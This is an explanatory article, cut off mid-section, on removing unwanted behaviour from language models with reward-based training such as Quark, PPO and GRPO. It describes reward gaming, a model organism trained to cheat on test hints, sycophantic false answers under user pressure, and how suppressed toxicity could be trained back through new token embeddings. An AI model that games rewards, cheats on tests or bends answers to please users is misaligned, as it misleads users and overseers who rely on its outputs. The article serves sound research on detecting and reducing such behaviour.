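# Unlearning unwanted behaviour in language models with reward-based reinforcement learning

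## What it means to unlearn a behaviour

Unlearning a behaviour means changing a trained language model so that it stops doing something, such as insulting people, flattering them or cheating on tests, while keeping its other abilities. A language model gets most of its skills from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it also picks up bad habits there. Later training can add more. One family of remedies, called reinforcement learning, lets the model write, gives each piece of writing a score called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) until low-scoring writing becomes rare.

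### An insult after a harmless prompt

A language model continuing a friendly greeting may write "how are you?", or it may write "you are" followed by an obscenity. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with this pair of replies. The problem is common. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, split 100,000 sentences from web text in half, gave the first halves to five language models, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, Google's automated toxicity detector. When the detector rated a prompt non-toxic, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a 48% chance of writing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For toxic prompts, the chance was 88%.

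The obvious fixes helped only partly. A blocklist of slurs and swearwords reduced the 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic web documents reduced it to 23%. A method that adjusts the model's internal state as it writes reduced it to 17%, although Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with this method because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

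Pretraining a new model on cleaner text would cost far more, and it is unclear how clean the text would have to be. Gehman and colleagues point to CTRL-WIKI, which they describe as trained on Wikipedia alone and which still reached 44% on harmless prompts. But in their set-up, CTRL-WIKI is the general CTRL model with a control token that selects Wikipedia-style text. It had therefore learned from other web text too, which weakens their point.

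### Policy, reward and reference model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. If a model had only two possible replies to a greeting, a polite question and an insult, the policy might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a user would see the insult about one time in ten. A real model generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) use the standard reinforcement learning terms, calling the words so far the state and the next word the action.

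Fine-tuning means training the existing weights further on a comparatively small amount of data. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers. If it sees a greeting followed by "how are you?" often enough, that reply becomes more likely. Lu and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because text that captures "non-toxic" in general is hard to collect, and a model can overfit to a small collection and lose abilities outside it. A toxicity detector is easier to obtain, but it scores finished replies, not single tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the score to find which way to move the weights.

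Reinforcement learning needs only that final number. The reward is high when the unwanted behaviour is absent; Lu and colleagues use a scale from 0 for toxic text to 1 for non-toxic text. Suppose the current policy produces four replies to a greeting, three polite and one insulting. These samples are called rollouts, and training on them is on-policy because they come from the current model rather than a fixed set of recorded replies. If polite replies get a reward of 1 and the insult gets 0, the average is 0.75. Each polite reply is 0.25 above the average, and the insult is 0.75 below it. These differences are called advantages. The update makes replies with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all four replies are insults, every advantage is zero and that prompt contributes nothing to the update. Developers therefore sometimes begin with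 a warm start, a short round of SFT that makes the wanted reply appear at least occasionally.

A policy that meets every prompt with "Thank you" would also earn full marks for politeness. That is reward gaming: the reward rises without achieving what it was meant to measure. The usual guard is a reference model, a fixed copy of the model (normally as it stood before the treatment), together with a penalty that grows as the trained policy strays from it. KL divergence measures the straying:

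$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y} p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs $y$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and depends on which one comes first. Take the reference model above, with 0.9 for the polite reply and 0.1 for the insult, and a trained policy that has moved to 0.99 and 0.01:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{trained}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.99}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.01}\approx 0.144$$

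$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{reference}) = 0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.9}+0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.1}\approx 0.071$$

The same change produces a KL divergence twice as large when the reference model comes first as when it comes second, and the gap widens as the insult becomes less likely. If the insult's probability falls to zero, the first divergence becomes infinite, while the second reaches only about 0.105. A penalty with the reference first therefore discourages the model from completely losing anything the original model used to write, including insults. Lu and colleagues used this direction, while Faal and colleagues used the other.

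The KL coefficient, β, sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. Faal and colleagues subtract β times ln(trained probability / reference probability) from the score of each rollout. With their starting value of β = 0.1 and the probabilities above, the polite reply's score drops from 1 to about 0.99, while the insult's rises from 0 to 0.23 because the insult is now rarer than in the reference model. The penalty pulls the model towards the whole reference distribution, including the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

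### Behaviour and knowledge as targets

Computer scientists first used "unlearning" for data. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and researchers asked whether a company could also remove one person's data from a model trained on it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the literature's "gold standard", which is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains those on which the model should stay the same. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal formally. An unlearned model passes if the average squared distance between its predictions on test inputs and those of the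 retrained model is no more than a small tolerance.

Retraining a model without the unwanted data is an imperfect ideal even for unlearning knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Someone who wants a song forgotten also seldom knows which quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus help the model recall it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found that forget sets assembled by searching for matching text often led to weak suppression.

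There is also a problem of principle, because the result of unlearning can depend on the order in which a model saw its training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied an identical unlearning procedure to each. The models diverged within a few steps, and the loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by over 20% with the order. For a simple linear model, they prove that the divergence grows exponentially, so one procedure cannot bring two models trained in different orders to the same retrained target. The result covers methods that use only the forget set, not those that also train on retained data.

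It is often unclear what one would delete to remove a behaviour. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model only on insecure computer code, and it then answered "Hey, I feel bored" by suggesting expired medications. A search of that code for bad medical advice would find none. The researchers knew the cause because they had arranged it, but a developer who finds the behaviour in a finished product may not. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a more general form of this difficulty, in which fine-tuning for one behaviour can bring out another that nobody targeted. Developers can use unlearning against the second behaviour, but only once someone has discovered the link.

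The behaviour may also draw on knowledge that the model should keep. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, give the example of a model that correctly says where Concorde was assembled when asked neutrally, but endorses the user's wrong guess when instructed to please the user. Erasing the fact would make matters worse. Unlearning has to break the link between the pressure and the false answer, which can't be done by lowering the probability of any single string of text. One of their two models answered held-out questions correctly under pressure 4.9% of the time. After it was trained to answer as it did without pressure, the figure was 73.1%. The training did not include those questions, so the answers must already have been in the model.

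*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made a model less able to write toxic text and less able to recognise it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the pretraining data of a one-billion-parameter model, up to a quarter of the mix. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the model became more toxic before detoxification, but it also became better at detecting toxicity and, up to a point, easier to detoxify. The researchers detoxified this small model with prompts and by steering its internal activations, so the finding is at best suggestive for reward-based training.

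Reinforcement learning can target knowledge as well as behaviour. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), for example, uses it to unlearn knowledge, with a reward that falls each time a forbidden concept appears in the output.

### Suppression, removal and three questions

Without a retrained model to compare against, we need another standard for calling a behaviour "unlearned". A behaviour is suppressed if it is rare under the tested conditions but returns easily under other prompts or after a little further training. It is removed if it stays absent in untested contexts and is about as hard to train back as in a model that never had it. That model serves as the reference, as the retrained model does when unlearning data. Tests can show that a behaviour has not been removed, but they cannot fully prove that it has, because they cannot cover every prompt.

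Other writers define removal and suppression differently. For Bogen and colleagues, removal means eliminating the effect of particular training data on the weights, and suppression means making an output less likely. Under these definitions, every method that fine-tunes on a reward is a suppression method, however lasting its effect. They remark that such methods resemble alignment more than unlearning. *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a stage between the two, in which the knowledge inside the model is weakened but not gone, and warns that knowledge may not have been deleted just because the model no longer outputs it. The behavioural definitions are easier to test because researchers don't first have to agree on what counts as knowledge inside a network.

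Any unlearning method raises three questions: is the behaviour gone now, is everything else the model does intact, and does the behaviour stay gone? Tang and Khanna evaluate along these lines, as do He and colleagues.

The first is the easiest to measure, but a good score on it can mislead. He and colleagues built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show one known misbehaviour so that treatments can be compared. Theirs cheats on multiple-choice questions by picking option E when the prompt claims that an expert has named it. One treatment, gradient ascent, trains directly against the cheating answers. On the small model Qwen3-4B, it cut the cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the treated model also answered only 0.7% of the questions with such hints correctly, compared with 42.9% for the original model before it was trained to cheat. The baseline needs care too, because the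 original model already followed the hint on 19.8% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

The usual checks can completely miss damage to a model's other behaviour. Tang and Khanna trained a model to keep giving its neutral answer under pressure. Its deception almost disappeared, and its scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not fall. But the model had also stopped following its instructions. When asked to keep a secret, it did so in 2 of 30 cases, compared with 27 before the training.

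A relearning test checks whether unlearning is durable by training the treated model further and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns. The extra training may use examples of the bad behaviour, as an attacker would, or ordinary material such as worked reasoning problems. Testing with ordinary material matters because developers and users routinely fine-tune models after release.

### Before the word "unlearning"

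Researchers used rewards to reduce unwanted text before the practice was called unlearning. In 2020 Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 with a penalty from a classifier of socially unacceptable behaviour. The classifier was originally trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. Unacceptable text fell by 27 to 61%, depending on the dataset, and human raters confirmed the drop. Later that year Gehman and colleagues wrote that models needed to "unlearn" toxicity, putting the word in quotation marks, but the remedies they tested used no reinforcement learning. In February 2022 Faal and colleagues combined a toxicity reward with a KL penalty on a small GPT-2. This cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 20 from 70% to 4% on toxic prompts, and from 23%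 to 0.5% on harmless ones. In May 2022 Lu and colleagues used the word "unlearn" without quotation marks for toxicity, repetition and unwanted sentiment. They proposed unlearning these behaviours by fine-tuning on signals of what *not* to do, which their algorithm, Quark, does by sorting the model's own outputs by reward.

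## Quark: sorting the model's own outputs by reward

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, labels a language model's outputs by their reward scores and trains the model to write text of the quality each label indicates. Lu and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Each label is an extra token placed before the prompt, much like the control token that makes CTRL write in the style of Wikipedia. After training, the developer puts the best label before every prompt so that the model writes the kind of text that scored highest.

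### One round, step by step

The developer starts with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a reward function, and adds K new reward tokens, r₁ to r_K, to the model's vocabulary. The model writes an output for each prompt, the reward function scores it, and the prompt, output and score go into a data pool. The developer then sorts the pool by score and divides it into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each output gets its group's reward token, from r₁ for the worst group to r_K for the best.

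The model then trains on examples from all the quantiles, drawn equally often, with the matching reward token in front of each prompt. It learns to predict the output token by token, as in SFT. In slightly different notation, the quantity that Lu and colleagues maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\Big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\,C_k(x,y)\Big]$$

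$$C_k(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r_k,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the part of it before token $t$, $D_k$ the k-th quantile, $|D_k|$ the number of examples in it, $p_0$ the reference model and $p_\theta$ the policy. The first term in the brackets is the log-probability of the output, given the prompt and the reward token. The second is the KL penalty, in which $C_k$ compares the two models' predictions for each next token. The reward itself does not appear in the formula. It affects training only through the sorting, so rescaling the scores makes no difference as long as their order stays the same.

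After some training, the model writes a new output for every prompt, this time with r_K in front. This step is called exploration. The developer adds the new outputs to the pool, keeps the old ones, and sorts everything again. The algorithm keeps collecting fresh samples, but Lu and colleagues describe it as off-policy because the model also trains on text that its earlier versions wrote.

Suppose there are ten prompts and five quantiles, and the first ten outputs score between 0.05 (a plain insult) and 0.98. After a round of training, the model writes ten more outputs under r₅, and these score between 0.80 and 0.99. The pool then looks like this:

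| Reward token | Scores after the first sampling | Scores after the second sampling |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 |
| r₂ | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 |
| r₃ | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 |
| r₄ | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 |
| r₅ | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

The output with a score of 0.95 was among the best in the first round but drops to r₄ in the second, although its text is the same. As the model improves, an output needs a higher score to get the best token. The average score in the worst group also rises, from 0.075 to 0.225, because the group now consists of milder outputs.

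The insult is still in the pool, with r₁ in front of it, and the first term of the objective trains the model to make it *more* probable after r₁. If its probability there rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its log-probability rises from −2.30 to −0.69, which improves that term. The insult becomes rarer after r₅ only because the examples for r₅ contain nothing like it.

In the first round, the pool is simply a sample of what the original model writes. Without the KL penalty, a policy that fitted this pool perfectly would satisfy

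$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(r_k\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)=p_0(y\mid x)$$

where $P(r_k\mid x)$ is the share of the original model's outputs for prompt $x$ that fall into quantile $k$. In other words, the first round splits the original model's behaviour into K parts and discards none of it. Exploration then shifts the mixture by adding better outputs.

### Toxicity

For their main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on 85,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They used Perspective API scores as the reward and sorted the model's outputs into five quantiles. They then tested the model on 10,000 other prompts, all non-toxic, and sampled 25 continuations for each. To see whether the effect carried over to a different kind of text, they also tested it on prompts from *WritingPrompts*, a story-writing dataset not used in training.

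They compared Quark with several older methods and with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models at the time. One of the older methods, DExperts, leaves GPT-2 unchanged and adjusts its word choices using two other models, one tuned on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic, along with perplexity, a rough measure of fluency. A perplexity of 12 means that a larger GPT-2 model gave each token an average probability (geometric mean) of one in 12. Lower is better on both measures.

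| Model | Toxic, web prompts | Perplexity, web prompts | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Quark reduced toxicity more than the other treatments did, with less loss of fluency. Variety, measured as the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text, fell slightly from 0.85 to 0.80 on the web prompts and stayed at 0.82 on the story prompts.

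A probability of 0.035 over 25 samples means that the model still produces some toxic text. The API would flag at least one in about 700 of its continuations of harmless web text, and more than that if the toxic ones cluster on a few prompts.

The size of the drop is also less certain than the table suggests, because Google keeps retraining Perspective API. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts where the published data had 21,744. They warn against comparing new scores with scores taken from earlier papers. Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, taking the figures for GPT-2 and DExperts from a 2021 paper and scoring only Quark and PPO themselves, in the first half of 2022. Changes to Perspective API are unlikely to explain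 a fifteenfold drop, but they make the exact ratio unreliable.

Human raters provided a check that doesn't depend on the API. On web prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark tied with PPO on these prompts, at 12% each, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline. Quark beat PPO on story prompts, by 15% to 8%, and raters found its text more fluent on both sets. The researchers ran too few repetitions to give error bars and wrote the PPO baseline themselves, so the evidence that Quark reduces toxicity better than PPO is weak. The comparison does show that Quark could match PPO with a much simpler procedure. Quark uses only the ordinary language-modelling loss and the KL penalty, without the second network that PPO needs to estimate how much reward to expect.

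### Sentiment and repetition

The sentiment experiment used the same model and number of quantiles, with a standard sentiment classifier as the reward. The aim was to make the model continue negative prompts positively, or the reverse. After neutral prompts, Quark raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 95%. After negative prompts, GPT-2 had written no positive continuations; Quark raised the share to 46.6%, and PPO to 43.1%. When the goal was negative sentiment, Quark lowered the share of positive continuations after positive prompts from 99.1% to 27.5%.

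So more than half the continuations of negative prompts were still negative. This may be partly because Quark ranks outputs across the whole pool rather than separately for each prompt. A prompt that always draws a negative continuation therefore contributes many examples to the low quantiles and hardly any to the top one. For such prompts, the model has to rely on what it learned about r₅ from easier prompts.

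To reduce repetition, Lu and colleagues used the smaller GPT-2 base and Wikipedia articles. Such a model gets stuck in loops if it always picks the most probable next token. When the untreated model continued a passage about an air force officer's career, it wrote that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel in 1951, again in 1952, and so on every year until the text ended. The reward was the fraction of word pairs in the output that are distinct, multiplied by the same fractions for runs of three and four words. If half of each are distinct, the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The researchers sorted the outputs into eight quantiles and generated half of the exploration samples by always picking the most probable token, so that the pool contained enough bad examples.

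Unlikelihood training was a strong competitor to Quark for reducing repetition. It adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for each token that would repeat earlier text, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. The penalty is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and only 0.11 when p is 0.1. The update therefore targets the specific tokens that should become less probable, whereas Quark uses only one score for a whole passage.

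| Method | Diversity score | Similarity to human text (MAUVE) | Overall human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 0.67 | 0.82 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone beat Quark alone on the overall human rating and on diversity, which Quark was optimising. Combining the two worked best by a wide margin, and they seem to correct different faults. When continuing the officer's career, the model trained only with unlikelihood stopped looping but produced stray symbols, while the model trained only with Quark wrote readable sentences that still promoted him too often. The combined model wrote fluent and varied prose but had him die in 1953 and apparently marry in 1963; the reward did not measure whether the text made sense.

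Unlikelihood training works well here because repetition is visible in individual tokens, whereas toxicity often isn't. In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) tried it on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies. The probability of at least one toxic reply in 25 was 0.453 with unlikelihood training and 0.450 with plain fine-tuning on the non-toxic conversations, so the token penalty added nothing. When a reply is offensive because of its overall meaning, a penalty on each word falls mostly on harmless words. Scoring the whole output avoids that problem but gives a less precise signal.

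### Why each part is there

Lu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of Quark one at a time and tested each version on the toxicity task with a separate set of validation prompts. On these prompts, the full method had a toxicity probability of 0.035 and a perplexity of 12.72.

Training only on the best quantile is simpler and reduced toxicity further, to 0.014, but it raised perplexity to 21.92 and lowered the ratio of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that quantile. The lower quantiles evidently help to keep the model's language varied, even though their texts earn less reward.

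Using a random reward token during exploration, instead of the best one, also makes Quark less effective at reducing toxicity. The highest toxicity score among 25 outputs averaged 0.286 with random tokens, compared with 0.194 for the full method. Much of the text sampled with random tokens is no better than what the pool already holds, so the top quantile improves slowly.

Sampling every round from the original model had a similar effect. The toxicity probability was 0.183, five times as high as when the model being trained wrote the new samples. Much of the benefit therefore comes from repeatedly sampling the improved model, not just from sorting and labelling a large supply of GPT-2's own text. More frequent exploration also lowered toxicity and increased variety for the same number of training steps.

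When Lu and colleagues dropped the reward tokens and trained on the best quantile, the toxicity probability was 0.146, about ten times the 0.014 they got by training on the same quantile with its token. They take this as evidence that the tokens are useful, but the result is hard to interpret because a token that appears in every training example contains no information about quality. Perhaps an unfamiliar token makes it easier for the network to move away from its earlier behaviour, though they did not test this. With one run per variant, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

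Adding quantiles makes the best token more selective. It stands for the top 20% of the pool with five quantiles and the top 10% with ten. Using more quantiles lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse. The KL penalty involves the same trade-off, since a larger β keeps the text more fluent but slightly more toxic.

### What remains under the other tokens

Quark trains the model to write low-reward text after a low-reward token, so the model can still produce the unwanted behaviour, and a user who can choose the token can ask for it. Lu and colleagues confirm that at every stage of training, tokens for lower-reward quantiles produced more toxic text. Toxicity did fall over time in all five quantiles, as it does in the toy example.

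Quark suppresses the behaviour, as the first section defines suppression. In tests, the behaviour is rare when the best token precedes the prompt, but the training objective preserves it with a different token. A company that runs the model on its own servers can insert the best token before every prompt and prevent users from changing it. It can't enforce this once the weights are public, and Lu and colleagues released trained models for all three tasks.

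Each reward token enters the network through its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Lu and colleagues propose that developers erase the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before releasing the model, so that nobody can request the bad quantiles directly. They expect this to make the unwanted behaviour less frequent but concede that it would not fully prevent it. They present the option as an advantage over some other reward-based methods.

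Erasing the embeddings would stop a casual user, but it would change only a few thousand of the model's 774 million weights. The other weights, which learned to turn those embeddings into toxic text, would stay the same. Someone with access to the model could add a new token and train its embedding on a few toxic examples until it had the same effect as the old one. The paper includes no relearning test to measure how much effort this would take.

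*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes models that learn from text with a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line. Such a model can also generate these tokens itself in the middle of a text, so in the toxicity experiments the sampling software sets the probability of both tokens to zero. This is a weaker precaution than erasing a token's embedding, because anyone running the model with their own software can quickly undo the setting, whereas an erased embedding has to be trained again.

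Lu and colleagues call Quark a tool for encouraging certain behaviour and "not a panacea". They do not claim to have removed any behaviour from the model, and they say Quark cannot guarantee safety or an absence of toxicity. They also point out that the procedure would work just as well with a reward for malicious text.

### What later work took from Quark

These results are from 2022, and the models had fewer than a billion parameters and were built to continue a text, not follow instructions. We can't infer from them how well the method would work on a current chatbot. Later researchers mostly borrowed the reward tokens and adapted them to other purposes.

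Quark handles one reward at a time, and Lu and colleagues named handling several at once as the next step. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) did this by giving each rewarded property its own set of tokens. The researchers trained T5-large, a 0.7-billion-parameter model, to explain its answers to quiz questions, after a warm start on explanations from GPT-3. Three separate rewards measured whether an explanation was plausible, free of repetition and consistent with the right answer, and a fourth measured whether the model's answer was right. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 57.6% after the warm start to 65.1%, and people preferred the new explanations in 83% of cases.

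*STEER* (2023) used the same idea for rewriting text in a different style. It replaced the single token for a combined score with separate tokens for style, fluency and similarity to the original, and reported a noticeable improvement in the rewards. A combined score can be the same for a fluent text in the wrong style and a clumsy one in the right style, but with separate tokens the model can learn what was wrong with each.

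Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, asked whether it would be better for a model never to learn the behaviour. They pretrained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence according to its toxicity score. The text these models generated had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Models that had ordinary pretraining and were given the labels only during fine-tuning stayed considerably more toxic, even when the fine-tuning covered 1.6 billion tokens, about half the data. This was not a test of Quark, because the fine-tuning used labelled documents and not the model's own samples. The results still suggest that unlearning a habit is harder than labelling it as bad from the beginning, although a model trained with the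 labels from the beginning also learns to write toxic text after the "bad" token.

Zheng and colleagues kept the idea of training on scored samples from the model but dropped the reward tokens. Their method, Click, takes a good and a bad output for the same prompt and trains the model until the good one is more probable by a fixed factor. In their sentiment experiment this factor was e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, which is little more than a factor of two per token in a text of 20 tokens. The bad output becomes less probable for every user, and there is no reward token to switch it back on. On the negative prompts, where Quark had done poorly, Click produced positive continuations 85.8% of the time, against 46.6% for Quark. Its text had a perplexity of 57.4, about four times that of Quark's.

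## Policy-gradient unlearning with PPO and GRPO

Quark uses the reward only to sort texts, whereas policy-gradient methods use it to compute the update. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the score determines how much the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. PPO, the baseline in Lu and colleagues' experiments, works this way, and so does GRPO, a newer, related algorithm. PURGE and RULE, two recent unlearning methods built on these algorithms, are meant to stop a model from revealing information about a particular person or book. PURGE rewards answers that avoid certain names and titles, and RULE rewards refusals.

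### From a score to an update

The policy gradient turns the score of a finished reply into a direction for the weights. The average reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's probability times its reward. When the weights change, the reward of a given reply stays the same and only its probability moves, and a developer can calculate exactly how that probability depends on each weight. The direction that raises the average reward fastest is

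$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a reply sampled from the policy $p_\theta$, and $A$ the reply's advantage. The last term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make $y$ more probable, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many rollouts. The size of a reply's advantage therefore sets the size of the push it gets.

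Using the plain reward instead of the advantage would give the same direction on average, because probabilities add up to 1 and no update can raise them all, but individual updates would be noisier. With a reward of 1 for a polite reply and 0 for an insult, a sampled insult would have no effect, and insults would become rarer only as polite replies became more likely. If the average reward is 0.75 and is subtracted, the insult has an advantage of −0.75, so the update lowers its probability directly.

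### PPO: small steps and a second network

Writing rollouts is slow, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, though, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the batch. Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI designed PPO (proximal policy optimisation) in 2017 to cope with this. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, give the version they use for unlearning, in which the policy maximises the average of this quantity over the tokens it wrote:

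$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range.

If ε is 0.2 and an obscene token with an advantage of −1 had a probability of 0.5 when the model generated it, the updates lower that probability until it reaches 0.4, where the ratio is 0.8. Below that point the clipped term is constant, so the token contributes no gradient until the model generates a new batch. With a positive advantage, the token would stop gaining probability at 0.6. The clip limits movement only in the intended direction, so if other changes in the network raised the obscene token to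 0.7, the update would still lower it.

PPO estimates advantages with a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.9 before the reply to a greeting begins and 0.6 once the language model has written "you are". If an obscenity follows and the reply earns 0, the simplest form of the calculation gives "you are" an advantage of −0.3 and the obscenity −0.6, so the obscenity receives most of the penalty. The value model is another large network to train, and its predictions may be poor at first.

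Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad (2023) used PPO in DeMem, a method for unlearning memorised text. The reward increases as the model's continuation becomes less similar to the memorised original. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe the intended result as a model that paraphrases the text but keeps its meaning. This would help a publisher who objects to word-for-word copying, but it would do little for someone whose medical history the model has memorised, since a paraphrase would still disclose it.

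### GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics, keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_W)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_W)}$$

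where $r_i$ is its reward, $W$ the number of answers in the group and std the standard deviation.

Take four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer earns a reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The good answer then gets +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. Four equal rewards still give no signal, even if every answer is perfect. (In practice, software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

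GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When the reply to the greeting ends in an obscenity, GRPO penalizes "you are" as much as the obscenity, and only many comparisons with polite replies that also contain "you are" can correct this. But GRPO saves the memory and computation that a value model needs. It still needs a source of reward, so Zaradoukas and colleagues are not quite right that it removes the need for an external *reward* network. PURGE needs no reward network because its reward is a simple search for words.

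### The cold start

A policy gradient can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If a clean answer has a probability of 1%, a group of 8 contains at least one clean answer 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the time, so about 92 prompts in 100 contribute no gradient except from the KL penalty. A group of 32 raises the chance to 27.5%, but each group requires four times as many answers. With 800 answers, a developer can form 100 groups of 8, about 7.7 of which will contain a clean answer, or 25 groups of 32, about 6.9 of which will.

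PPO has the same problem despite its value model. If nearly every rollout gets a reward of zero, the value model learns to predict zero, and the advantages disappear.

A warm start helps because, when clean answers are rare, a modest increase in their probability produces many more groups with both clean and unclean answers. If a short round of SFT raises the probability of a clean answer from 1% to 20%, a group of 8 contains both kinds 83% of the time. Reinforcement learning can then take over, since most groups contain answers to compare. The SFT examples only have to make clean answers common enough to sample, so they don't need to cover every question or teach the final behaviour well.

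By the same arithmetic, once the unwanted answer is down to 1% at the end of training, about 92% of groups of 8 contain no unwanted answers, and little training signal remains. This makes it hard to eliminate the behaviour completely by sampling alone. The training curve could look as if unlearning is complete when the model still misbehaves in one answer out of a hundred.

### PURGE: a list of forbidden names

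Zaradoukas and colleagues call their method PURGE, for Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure. They tested it mainly on RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark for making a model forget famous people such as Stephen King. RWKU doesn't provide the original training text, so researchers first have to work out what the model has learned.

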